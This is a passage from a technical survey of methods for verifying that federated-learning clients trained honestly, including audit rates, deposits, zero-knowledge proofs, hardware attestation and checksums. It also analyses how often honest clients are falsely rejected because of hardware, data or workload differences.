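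The client must also store the intermediate models in case the server chooses to check. At four bytes per parameter, 19 copies of the 431,000-parameter LeNet take up about 33 megabytes. If all the weights of a model the size of BERT-Base are trained, 19 copies take up 8.4 gigabytes, and saving Adam's two running averages as well would triple that. This is manageable for a hospital but not for most phones. With LoRA, the client would need to save only the added weights.

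Even full replay would not verify a client's sample count. A client could commit to 9,000 copies of one image, or to 9,000 invented images, train on them as instructed and pass. The commitment fixes which data the client uses but does not prove that the samples are real or distinct.

### How often to audit

Because hidden replay is expensive, OPFL audits only a small random share of updates. If the server audits each client in each round with probability p, and every false update fails when audited, the probability of catching a client at least once in m bad rounds is

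1 − (1 − p)^m

| Audit rate | 1 bad round | 10 bad rounds | 100 bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

At a 1% audit rate, a free-rider that skips training in 100 rounds is more likely than not to face at least one audit. A model poisoner that needs only one round to do its damage escapes an audit 99% of the time, and still escapes 90% of the time if the audit rate rises to 10%.

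A client may also do a lot of damage before the server catches it. At a 1% audit rate, a client that cheats in every round gets an average of 99 false updates into the shared model before its first audit. OPFL excludes the update that fails the audit but does not undo the earlier ones.

An auditor can fix the total number of checks instead of deciding independently whether to check each part of a training run. In an example by Jin and colleagues, 100 of a run's 1,000 parts are false, and an auditor who checks ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one false part. Checking each part independently with 1% probability lowers that chance to 63%, since it sometimes produces fewer than ten checks.

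Jin and colleagues recommend collecting all commitments before checking any, because a cheating provider might use early audits to predict later ones. A federated server cannot wait until training ends, because it must check each round's updates before averaging them. It can instead choose each audit by an independent random draw, so that a client's past audits don't help it predict the next one.

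### Deposits

A deposit can deter a client that would probably escape detection. Su and colleagues work through the case of a client that skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds and saves computation worth one unit. Let P be the probability of catching it and D its deposit. They also allow a 1% chance, over the whole training, that an honest client loses its deposit by mistake. Cheating then changes the client's expected gain by

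1 − (P − 0.01) · D

The deposit has to be large enough to make this negative. Su and colleagues add a margin of 10% and set

D = 1.1 / (P − 0.01)

With a 10% audit rate, P is almost 1 and the deposit is 1.11 units. Reducing the audit rate to 1% lowers P to 0.634 and raises the deposit to 1.76 units, an increase of only 59%.

The required deposit depends heavily on the number of bad rounds. For a single bad round at a 1% audit rate, P is 0.01, so the denominator is zero and no deposit is large enough. This slightly overstates the problem, because the formula leaves out the chance that the cheating client loses its deposit by mistake in one of its honest rounds. Including that chance gives a deposit of about 110 times the gain, which few clients would agree to pay.

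Saved computation may also be a poor measure of what an attacker gains. If the 100 skipped gradients would have cost one cent to compute, the deposit at a 1% audit rate is less than two cents. A deposit that small might deter a free-rider, but not someone who would profit if a bank's credit-risk model approved bad loans. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such benefits are hard to quantify and recommend setting deposits conservatively.

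But large deposits make false rejections more costly for honest clients. Over 1,000 rounds, a client can expect ten audits at a 1% audit rate and 100 at a 10% rate. For an honest client to have a 1% overall risk of losing its deposit, the false rejection rate per audit must be about 0.1% with ten audits and 0.01% with 100. More frequent audits therefore require a more reliable comparison as well as more computation.

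### The reported speed-ups

Su and colleagues estimate how long checking would take for five clients that train a smaller version of LeNet, with 61,700 parameters, for 1,000 rounds. Each client computes one gradient from one image per round. Replaying all 5,000 gradients and averaging them in multi-party computation would take about 1,920 seconds, compared with 19.5 seconds at a 1% audit rate. The reported 98.6-fold speed-up comes almost entirely from replaying only 1% of the gradients.

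The paper also reports that OPFL is 625.5 times faster than a system based on zero-knowledge proofs. Su and colleagues extrapolated that system's running time from its own paper and estimated the running time of multi-party computation from their implementation, on different hardware. They call the comparison a cost analysis and caution against reading it as a strict speed-up of the whole system.

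The times also leave out communication, commitments and calibration. Communication could add a lot of time, because parties that multiply hidden numbers have to exchange messages throughout the computation. The committee must also check every gradient against its hash, so the time spent on these checks does not fall with the audit rate. Even without this extra time, hidden replay took about 0.4 seconds per gradient for a tiny network and a single image, and the paper gives no comparable times for BERT-Base or Qwen3.

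## Proofs and protected hardware that vouch for the training run

A client can send evidence that it trained as reported, so the auditor doesn't have to replay the training. The server can check this evidence in milliseconds without seeing the client's data. The evidence can be a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, or an attestation signed by protected hardware. The server can also ask each client for a gradient on a batch that the server chooses. This test takes much less computation, but it checks only which model the client holds.

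### What a proof of training establishes

EIFFeL and RiseFL use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an update is short enough. The same technique can cover the training that produced the update. For one local step, the client commits to its batch b, to the model w before the step and to the model w′ after it. It then proves that the committed values satisfy

w′ = w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

The server learns that the equation holds but nothing else about the batch or the intermediate models. For 20 steps, the client proves 20 such equations, linked by commitments to the intermediate models. A client that invented its update would have to prove at least one false equation.

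For training steps on committed data, the audit is complete, because an honest client can always produce a valid proof, and sound for practical purposes, because a dishonest client has only a negligible chance of proving a false equation. The audit also needs no tolerance for numerical differences, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers and the client must round as the proof prescribes, so honest computers get identical results.

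The drawback is that proofs take a lot of computation. The client's software first has to rewrite the training step as a system of equations using only additions and multiplications. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs needs 10,000 multiplications for a single image, and calculating the gradients takes roughly another 20,000. An ordinary processor handles these quickly, but a proof adds cryptographic work for every equation. Operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero are hard to express as additions and multiplications, so they need lookup tables. Each training step also changes the model's parameters, so the client has to make new cryptographic commitments to them.

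Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 13 systems for verifiable federated learning. They estimate that the work needed to verify local training grows with the product of model size, dataset size and number of epochs, while the work needed to verify a limit on the finished update grows with model size alone. Two of the systems prove complete training runs, but one handles only a lightweight image network and the other only naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that any proof that follows training step by step requires work proportional to the number of steps.

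### ZKSL and Falafel

Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ZKSL*, prove training steps in a different form of federated learning, where organisations hold different information about the same people. A bank might know someone's salary and an insurer the same person's claims. Each runs the first layers of a network on its own data and passes the results to the organisation that holds the labels, such as whether each person repaid a loan. That organisation runs the remaining layers and sends gradients back. At every step, each participant proves that it ran its layers correctly on committed data and updated its parameters as prescribed. (ZKSL is the system with which Su and colleagues compared OPFL's cost.)

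ZKSL saves time by proving each layer separately and in parallel, then checking that the committed output of one layer is the committed input of the next. It also links the proof to the commitments without calculating hashes inside the proof. To speed up proofs of lookups in tables that turn categories, such as occupations, into lists of numbers, the prover uses a random vector to condense each row into one number, then proves that this number belongs to the right row. With a table of 20,000 rows, this reduced the time to prove 64 lookups from 38.9 seconds to 2.6.

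Zheng and colleagues compared ZKSL with KAIZEN, an earlier system for proofs of training, on a computer with a 32-core processor. The table gives the time needed to prove one training step.

| Network | Parameters | KAIZEN | ZKSL with parallel layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | about 62,000 | 123.9 s | 11.9 s |
| AlexNet | about 0.5 million | 213.2 s | 98.1 s |
| VGG11 | about 1.4 million | 386.5 s | 213.7 s |

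The LeNet times are for a batch of only two images. With eight images, ZKSL took 49.1 seconds and KAIZEN 183.7, so ZKSL's advantage fell from tenfold to less than fourfold. ZKSL needed about six seconds per image at every batch size tested. At that rate, a client with 1,000 images would take about an hour and 40 minutes to prove one epoch. Proving was much faster on a machine with eight graphics cards, where the proofs for one LeNet step took about 2.4 seconds in total, compared with 0.03 seconds for the training itself. Each party took five to seven milliseconds to check proofs.

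ZKSL also lets participants start the next training round while their computers are still proving the last one. If a proof fails, they return to an earlier state. This reduced the time for a LeNet round from 2.75 seconds to 1.39. A server that did the same in federated averaging would briefly build on unverified updates, so it would have to keep older models to restore if a proof failed.

For ordinary federated learning with a central server, *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) reports a 70-kilobyte proof for one round of LeNet training, which takes about 150 seconds to generate. Earlier systems took about as long, but their proofs were 10 to 15 times larger. Falafel also proves that the server averaged the updates correctly, which protects clients from a dishonest server.

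A server that relies on these proofs has to trust the cryptography and the software that turns training into equations, but not the client's device. ZKSL also needs a one-time setup, which is secure if at least one contributor was honest.

A proof of training would catch both the fabricator and the under-reporter, because neither can prove that its claimed steps lead to its update. The slow client could prove its 10 steps if the system lets clients prove steps separately, but not if it accepts only a single proof covering exactly 20 steps. The client with mislabelled data would pass, since Zheng and colleagues assume that someone has checked the data before the client commits to it. Falafel relies on a trusted auditor for this check.

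### Proofs about the finished update

Proving a property of the finished update takes much less computation than proving the training itself, because the proof doesn't have to cover the training steps. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the server trains a benchmark model on 400 clean samples and sends it to every client. Each client trains its own model, proves how similar it is to the benchmark, and sends the server the proof with a hash of the model. The server then requests models only from the clients with the highest similarity.

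Each proof is 128 bytes regardless of model size. But larger models take longer to prove, and the tests covered only 8 to 4,096 parameters. In an experiment with 20 clients whose images contained different amounts of noise, choosing the four most similar models gave higher accuracy than choosing four at random.

Wang and colleagues argue that the proofs prevent free-riding, but they also assume that every client trains honestly. Without that assumption, a free-rider could submit the benchmark it had just received. The submission's similarity to the benchmark would be exactly 1, its proof would be valid, and the free-rider would rank first.

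*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure to set each client's weight in the average, which the client calculates itself. The weight is the cosine similarity between the client's update and a reference update from trusted data, or zero if the similarity is negative. The client proves that it calculated the weight correctly from the update it encrypted, but the proof does not establish how it obtained that update. Because the weight does not depend on a declared sample count, a client gains nothing by exaggerating how much data it has.

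Accuracy proofs have a similar gap. VerifBFL, which Rizzini and colleagues include in their survey, proves that a client's model reaches a stated accuracy. Late in training, the shared model may already be that accurate, so a free-rider could return it unchanged and still produce a valid proof.

These proofs cannot catch the under-reporter, because they do not involve a step count. They catch the fabricator only if its invented update lacks the required property. The client with mislabelled data might fail, but so might an honest client whose data differ from the server's reference data. The slow client will usually pass, as long as its ten steps moved the model in a similar direction. The server must also trust that its reference data are clean and suitable for judging the clients' data.

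### Sentinel's signed record of a training run

Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the device's other software can't read or change. In standard remote attestation, this area signs a hash of the program it runs, together with a random number from the verifier. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash.

Protected areas on small devices often have too little capacity for a whole training run. Rizzini and colleagues describe one system that protects only the network's final layers and another that leaves much of the arithmetic to an unprotected graphics processor. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, instead leave all the training outside and protect only a recorder. Their system, Sentinel, works as follows:

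1. Before training starts, the operator adds reporting calls to the training program. They record its control flow (the order in which it calls functions, returns from them and takes branches) and its use of critical variables.
2. At the start of each round, the server sends the client the shared model and a challenge, which is a random number for that round only.
3. The client's software makes the learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset read-only, then trains. The recorder logs the control flow and how the program uses the weights, gradients and loss.
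4. When training ends, the protected area signs a hash of the control-flow record CF, the variable record CV, the update Δ and the challenge ch: σ = Sign(H(CF, CV, Δ, ch)).
5. The server checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the records with what the program should have done. Only the optimiser may change the weights, for example, and gradients must come from the model's backward pass. The server averages the updates that pass.

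The challenge stops a client from reusing an old report. The signature covers the update, so the client also can't replace the update after signing. However, the server needs the individual update to check the signature, so Sentinel would need changes to work with secure aggregation.

### Counting steps from the record

The control-flow record could also show how many steps a client took, although Zhang and colleagues do not use it for this. Each pass through the training loop loads a batch, calculates the loss and gradients, and calls the optimiser. If the recorder logs every optimiser call, the number of calls equals the number of local steps. One epoch on 1,000 samples in batches of 50 should produce 20 calls.

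Checking that the program followed a permitted path doesn't confirm the count, because a permitted path can repeat the loop once or 100 times. The server therefore has to count the calls itself. It could then ignore the client's report and divide the update by the recorded count, as FedNova requires for plain gradient steps. The under-reporter and the slow client both took ten steps, so both updates would be divided by ten and neither client would gain or lose influence.

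### Sentinel's overhead and detection results

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on Raspberry Pi computers. Recording lengthened training by 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. For MobileNetV3-small, a compact image network, trained on 256 clothing images, recording lengthened one epoch from 15.7 to 18.7 seconds. The record took up 119 kilobytes, and the server checked it in 6.3 milliseconds. The record's size roughly doubled when the number of images doubled, so 1,000 images would produce about 460 kilobytes.

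The researchers tested detection in a federation of 100 clients. Attackers either redirected the program to a malicious optimiser or replaced honest updates with harmful ones. In eight tests, the attackers tried to make the shared model misclassify images that contained a hidden trigger. They succeeded on 8% to 71% of these images under plain averaging, on at least 97% under Krum and on none with Sentinel.

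The results are less clear for attacks that only aimed to lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that Sentinel achieved the highest accuracy, but their figures include exceptions. When attackers redirected the optimiser on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, the model reached 68.5% accuracy with a median and 67.2% with Sentinel. They also give no false rejection rate, which would show whether interruptions or software differences on honest devices produce unexpected records.

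Sentinel requires trust in the processor, the recorder, the added reporting calls and the privileged software that protects those calls. Rizzini and colleagues stress that the protected area records the training but doesn't run it, and that attacks on processor design often weaken such hardware's guarantees. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who breaks into someone else's device remotely, and Sentinel doesn't directly defend against physical attacks. A free-rider that owns its computer and controls the operating system might be able to disable the protection around the reporting calls.

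If these parts are secure, Sentinel catches the fabricator, which has no valid record of 20 steps. It also catches the under-reporter if the server counts optimiser calls. The slow client passes only if the server's description of permitted behaviour allows an early stop. The client with mislabelled data passes because making a dataset read-only does not correct its labels.

### SLAPP's proofs of data collection and training

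In *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) extend the evidence back to when a device collects its data. Their system, SLAPP, runs on small sensors with TrustZone-M, ARM's hardware for separating a device's secure software from everything else. Other software can enter the secure part only at fixed points, so it can't skip part of a protected function by jumping into the middle.

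SLAPP builds on proof of execution, an existing method in which the server sends a challenge and asks the device to run a particular function. The device runs it from beginning to end, and the device's secure part signs the function's code, the challenge and the output. This is enough for a function that only reads a sensor, but the method doesn't allow outside inputs or stored data. Training needs both, since it combines the server's model with readings the device collected earlier. SLAPP's stateful proofs allow both, as long as an earlier proven run produced the stored data.

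A smart thermostat, for example, could run a collection function every hour that reads the temperature and adds it to a local dataset. Later, the server would send the shared model, a learning rate and a number of epochs. The thermostat would run the training function and return the new model with a proof, while the readings stayed on the device. If malware had changed a stored reading from 19 to 40 degrees, the dataset would no longer match the output of the proven collection runs, and the thermostat could not produce a valid proof of training.

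This origin check lets SLAPP catch some poisoned data that the other audits accept. The mislabelled-data client fails if malware changed the labels after collection. The client passes if the device's owner entered the wrong labels or someone held a hairdryer to the sensor, because the data still come from proven runs. SLAPP could also help detect false sample counts, because a server that requests every collection run can calculate how many readings the device should have.

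The fabricator fails the check because it never ran the training function. The under-reporter can't misstate its work, since the server sets the number of epochs and the proof covers the whole function. For the same reason, the slow client has no proof if it stops halfway. In SLAPP's training function, each epoch is a single step on the full dataset, so the server could request one epoch at a time and keep the epochs the device finishes.

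The server has to trust the hardware, the software in the secure part and the correctness of the collection and training functions. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude physical attacks and assume the functions contain no exploitable bugs. They built prototypes on a development board and report that the design adds little running time and memory use. The processors are low-cost microcontrollers, which suit simple sensor models better than large neural networks.

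### A checksum from a batch the server chooses

*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) proposes a test that needs neither special hardware nor a proof. The test targets clients that alter their copy of the shared model to extract information about other clients' data. It assumes a trusted server and a small group of organisations.

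In each round, the server uses a secret seed to generate a batch of 16 samples. It calculates the gradient on this batch at the current shared model and asks every client to do the same. Each side then computes a checksum by rounding every gradient entry to a multiple of 1% of the gradient's average magnitude, dividing the entries into blocks of 256 and hashing each block. A client fails if more than 5% of its block hashes differ from the server's. This tolerance allows for rounding differences between honest clients' computers, which affected up to 3.2% of blocks in tests on four machines. Graphics processors caused much larger differences, so clients must use a CPU for this calculation.

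A model with 26.3 million parameters has 102,601 blocks. The server requests only 256 of them, chosen unpredictably, which reduces the response from 1.74 megabytes to 4.35 kilobytes and the server's work to 32 milliseconds per round.

On CIFAR-10, the checksum detected attackers in all 48 cases where they altered the model before answering. At least 65% of the attackers' blocks differed from the server's, while none of the honest clients' blocks did. The test also worked with 50 clients and when 40% of clients were malicious, because the server compares each client's answer with the server's own calculation, not with other clients' answers.

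A correct checksum shows that the client can calculate one gradient on the model it received. The calculation uses the server's batch, so it provides no evidence that the client trained on its own data. Kuehne-Schlinkert showed this with attackers that kept an untouched copy of the model for the challenge and tampered with another copy. The test caught none of them in 48 cases. Their checksums were identical to those of honest clients, so no change to the tolerance could separate the two groups. Kuehne-Schlinkert concludes that evidence of the training itself requires attested execution or a proof of training.

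All four test clients would pass this test. The fabricator only has to calculate the requested gradient before inventing its update, and the under-reporter can answer correctly and then misstate its steps. The slow client and the client with mislabelled data would pass because they hold the right model. The test can still find clients that work from an outdated or damaged copy of the model.

### Why response times are unreliable evidence

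Kuehne-Schlinkert also measured how long each client took to answer the challenge. A client that analyses the shared model without altering it returns a correct checksum, but the extra work might delay its answer. The server can compare each response time with those of the other clients in the round or with the client's own earlier times.

Comparing a client with its own past caught none of these attackers because they did the extra work in every round, so the delay became part of their normal response time. Comparing clients with each other caught all of them under steady conditions, but random network delays caused many false rejections. In simulations with rounds of about 0.85 seconds, the false rejection rate was zero with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, 50% at 200 milliseconds and 78% at 400 milliseconds.

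The network was only one cause. Two real connections, from Europe to North America and to Australia, typically varied by only about 2.5 milliseconds. But when Kuehne-Schlinkert repeated identical tests on one otherwise idle computer, the comparison with past times flagged anywhere from 0 to 4 of the 16 honest clients, even though the checksums were the same every time.

An attacker can also answer first and analyse the model later, or delay its answer to match the typical response time. A more basic limitation for auditing training is that the measurement covers only the 16-sample challenge, not the client's local steps, so it can't distinguish 20 steps from none. Comparing the slow client with faster devices could also flag it for its hardware alone.

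## When honest clients are flagged: differences in hardware, data and workload

Honest clients fail audits mainly because their hardware rounds numbers differently from the auditor's, their data differ from other clients' data, or they do more or less work than the audit expects. How much each reason matters depends on the audit.

| Audit | Hardware | Data | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the update's norm for the claimed steps | Needs only a small margin for rounding | No effect if clients clip their gradients | Privacy noise or an unreported batch size can break the limit |
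| Comparison with other clients or a server's reference update | Negligible | Main cause of false flags | More or fewer steps change the update |
| Replay of the client's own batches | Main cause of false flags | Small, through calibration | Fails if the auditor replays the wrong steps or settings |
| Proof of training | None, because all computers round alike | None | Fails if the proof must cover a fixed number of steps |
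| Attested training program | Little, because the record covers what ran, not exact results | None | Fails if the program must run to the end |

### Why honest computers get different results

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

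Real computers keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of additions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that a GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and that different types of GPU split it differently. In one example, adding 10.02, 13.162813... and 0.2 in two different orders gives slightly different 32-bit totals. After rounding to 16 bits, one total is 23.375 and the other about 23.391.

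Results can differ between machines for reasons other than the order of additions. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, some machines calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, and some replace numbers very close to zero with zero. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different machines. Srivastava and colleagues saw this on five types of GPU, which agreed only when the program requested at most 40,960 random numbers at a time. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it makes results repeatable only on the same kind of machine.

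A rounding difference in one step changes the model slightly, which changes the next gradient. In the earlier one-parameter example, each step would shrink such a difference. But a neural network's loss also curves downwards in some directions, and each step enlarges a difference along those directions. If it grew by 5% per step, a difference of 0.0000001 would reach 0.000013 after 100 steps and 0.23 after 300.

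Even so, hardware differences are small compared with other variation in training. Srivastava and colleagues found that the distance between the final parameters of two trained models averaged 1.1 when only the type of GPU differed and 133.2 when the order of the data differed. An auditor who compares clients with each other can therefore ignore hardware, but one who replays a client's training with a tight tolerance must account for it.

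### Replay that matches on different hardware

One way to remove these differences is to calculate with extra digits and then round. Srivastava and colleagues train with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits. This usually works, but occasionally the client's and auditor's results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if both round to whole numbers and the client gets 2.4999 where the auditor gets 2.5001, the client rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3, which increases the difference from 0.0002 to 1.

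To prevent this, the client logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies those choices. The log gives a direction only for values near a rounding boundary, because copying the direction for other values would cause errors. For example, if the client gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor that gets 1.9999 and also rounds down ends up with 1.

With this method, replay matched the original training exactly for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Compared with ordinary training, training with this method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

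The main drawback is storage. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the client cannot predict which ones, so it has to log an entry for every value it rounds. After compression, the log was 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. A federated client that trained ResNet-50 for 20 steps would have to store about 1.9 gigabytes per round. If it committed to the whole log first, it could send only the part for the steps the auditor chose to replay. Coarser rounding might make the log unnecessary. When the researchers rounded to 27 bits, the auditor needed no corrections, but training took longer.

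A dishonest client could falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues point out that this would let the client choose only among models that the agreed data and settings could have produced with different rounding. They consider a harmful choice unlikely but leave a full analysis to future work.

Other researchers instead make all hardware perform operations in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that does this for additions. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any of its training steps, bit for bit, on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors. For the results to match, every machine has to work within the limits of the most limited one. Apple's GPUs replace numbers very close to zero with zero, for example, so RepOps makes the other machines do the same.

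Fixing the order of additions can slow the computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for one method of running language models. *CertiSum* (2026) often avoids this loss by training with MXFP4, a four-bit number format. Products of these short numbers have few digits, so a 32-bit total can often hold their exact sum, and the order then doesn't matter. CertiSum got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and was often faster than training in BF16, a common 16-bit format.

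If all clients and the auditor use such software, the auditor can demand an exact match, and differences in hardware cause no false rejections. However, the auditor must run the same arithmetic on the client's data. OPFL's committee cannot do this, so it still needs a tolerance. An auditor that replays steps inside protected hardware, as Jin and colleagues propose for outsourced fine-tuning, could in principle use RepOps, which runs on ordinary processors.

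### Rare classes and small datasets

After one local step, a client's update is approximately a mixture of the updates that each class in its data would produce alone. Sun and colleagues base FUSE on this approximation. Suppose there are ten classes whose updates have the same length and are at right angles to each other. A client with equal amounts of all ten returns their average. A client with only one class returns an update about 72 degrees away from that average, although it trained just as honestly. An audit that rejected updates more than 60 degrees from the average would reject this client in every round.

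Small datasets add chance variation. The random error in an average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it is ten times as large for a client with 10 samples as for one with 1,000.

Using a reference update from the server or a third party, instead of other clients' updates, does not solve this. *FL-OA* points out that the reference data have their own distribution, so honest updates differ from the reference too. Distances also become less informative as the number of parameters grows, because the gap between the largest and smallest distances shrinks relative to the smallest distance. FL-OA changes local training to make clients' updates more alike. This requires a second gradient calculation in every step, and a replay would have to include the change.

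A replay avoids this problem because it compares the one-class client with the result of training on that class. The data can still affect the size of numerical errors, which is why OPFL rejected many honest clients whose data contained long sentences when its calibration was too short.

Sun and colleagues measured how often FUSE rejected honest updates from clients with different losses. The loss shows how badly the shared model fits a client's data, so it is a rough measure of how unusual the data are. The table combines results for seven attacks.

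| Dataset | Lowest-loss half of honest updates | Next 30% | Highest-loss 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.15% | 1.44% | 3.45% |
| MNIST | 4.74% | 5.19% | 5.67% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 1.51% | 0.89% | 1.07% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 5.53% | 6.02% | 11.19% |

On AGNews, FUSE was about twice as likely to reject the clients that the model fitted worst as those it fitted best. The other datasets show little or no such pattern, so FUSE mostly avoids penalising unusual clients. H-nobs, which relies on the size of updates, does much worse. In the first 300 rounds, it rejected 22% to 36% of honest updates from the fifth of clients with the highest loss, depending on the dataset, and 70% to 92% under the worst attack. This is partly because the fairness method in these experiments deliberately enlarges updates from high-loss clients.

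These rates all come from one level of unevenness in the clients' class proportions. Sun and colleagues also varied the unevenness on MNIST, but reported only accuracy, which stayed between 92.4% and 92.9% under the worst attack. We can't tell from this how many honest updates FUSE rejected. In the tests described earlier, FedREDefense flagged no honest clients even when CIFAR-10 was divided more unevenly, while FLDetector flagged anywhere from none to all of them, depending on the attack.

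Results on easy datasets may not carry over to harder ones. Khan and colleagues found that about 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used only MNIST, on which models resist poisoning well even without a defence.

### Partial epochs and different batch sizes

The slow one of the four test clients passes if the auditor replays the 10 steps it reports, but fails if the auditor replays all 20. In the one-parameter example with ηλ = 0.1, 10 steps cover 65% of the distance to the best value and 20 steps cover 88%, so the replayed update would be 35% larger than the one the client sent.

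If a server rejects every client that does not complete its prescribed epochs, its false rejection rate is at least the share of honest clients that stop early, however accurate the replay is. If 10% of honest clients stop early, the rate is at least 10%. The reporting format can also cause honest clients to be rejected. If clients can report only whole epochs, a client that completes half an epoch has to report incorrectly that it completed zero or one.

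A change in batch size can also make an honest client fail. Suppose a phone runs short of memory and uses batches of 25 instead of 50, so one epoch takes 40 steps instead of 20. With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradients clipped to length 1, the limit on the update's norm is 0.2 for 20 steps and 0.4 for 40. An honest update of norm 0.3 fails if the server assumes 20 steps but passes if the server uses the phone's reported 40. Replaying the training with batches of 50 would also give the wrong result. Even if the phone's report is true, the server may not allow smaller batches.

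Comparisons with a reference update become less reliable as clients take more training steps, even when the server knows how many they take. Sun and colleagues had clients take one, two or five steps on MNIST and trained the server's reference updates for the same number of steps. FUSE's false rejection rate rose from 5% with one step to 8% with two or five, while the share of malicious updates it caught fell from 88% with one step to 81% with two and 79% with five.

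### Lost connections and restarts

If a client loses its connection after training, it may deliver its update a round late. Suppose the server sent out a model whose only parameter was 4.0, and the client trained it to 3.8, a change of −0.2. Meanwhile, the shared model's parameter has moved to 3.5. If the client returns its whole model and the server subtracts the current one, the server gets +0.3 instead of −0.2. The client's report should therefore identify the model it started from.

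An interruption during training can also erase the optimiser's stored state. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and a constant gradient of 1, the accumulated momentum reaches 6.5 after ten steps, and the eleventh step uses 6.9. If the software restarts after step ten and resets the momentum to zero, the eleventh step uses 1 instead. The auditor can reproduce this only if the client reports the restart.

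The audit itself can fail for the same reason. Srivastava and colleagues' scheme fails any party that does not provide requested evidence in time. This is reasonable for a company that sells training services, but harsh for phones. A phone with a 6% chance of dropping out of each audit, similar to the dropout rate per round in Google's system, would have a 46% chance of failing at least one of ten audits for that reason alone.

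### Privacy noise

The random noise that some clients add for privacy may be tiny for each parameter but large in total. If a model has a million parameters and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 0.001, the noise alone has a norm of about 1. That is twice the limit of 0.5 for 50 plain steps in the earlier example, so every honest client that adds this noise would fail.

The server could raise the limit to allow for the noise. Adding this noise typically increases the norm of an honest update from 0.5 to about 1.12, so the limit would have to be slightly higher than that. But an attacker that adds no noise could then send a harmful update more than twice as long as before.

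Replay can avoid this problem if the auditor reproduces the noise exactly. Donaghy and colleagues calculate each random number from a seed and the number's position in the sequence, which gives the same numbers on every machine. However, a server that knew the seed could subtract the noise and remove the privacy protection, so the replay would have to hide both the seed and the noise from the server. The client also should not choose the seed by itself, because it could try many seeds and keep the noise that suited it best.

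### The risk over many audits

A false rejection rate that looks low for one audit can be high for a client that faces many. The formula for catching a cheating client also gives an honest client's risk. If f is the false rejection rate, the chance of at least one false flag in m independent audits is

1 − (1 − f)^m

With a rate of 1%, an honest client has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 100 audits.

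| False rejection rate per audit | 10 audits | 100 audits | 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.19% | 1.9% | 17% | 85% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.6% | 23% | 93% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses a rate from *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026), whose system quarantined 2.6% of normal updates in a test on synthetic data, meeting its target of at most 3%. The test had 12 vendors, and about two-thirds of them took part in each of 80 rounds, or about 54 updates per vendor. But at a 2.6% quarantine rate, an honest vendor submitting that many updates would have a 76% chance of having at least one quarantined.

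False flags are often not independent. A client with unusual data or hardware may fail every audit, while others never fail. An average false-flag rate of 1% could mean that every client fails one audit in 100, or that one client in 100 fails all its audits. In the second case, the model never learns from that client's data. Measuring the rate separately for each client would distinguish the two cases.

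### What zero observed errors can establish

If an experiment has no false rejections in n independent honest trials, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. With a true rate of f, the chance of seeing no false rejections is (1 − f)^n, and setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the bound.

Su and colleagues tested 1,600 honest steps per model without a rejection. The false-flag rate could still be about 0.19%, which would mean a 17% chance of at least one false flag in 100 audits. The uncertainty may be larger, because consecutive steps of one training run resemble each other and so are not fully independent trials.

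The deposit calculation described earlier requires a false-flag rate of about 0.1% per audit for a client that faces 10 audits and 0.01% for one that faces 100. Confirming these rates would take about 3,000 and 30,000 trials on honest clients, respectively, with none flagged. The trials would also have to cover the devices, input lengths and workloads of real clients.

### What a wider tolerance lets through

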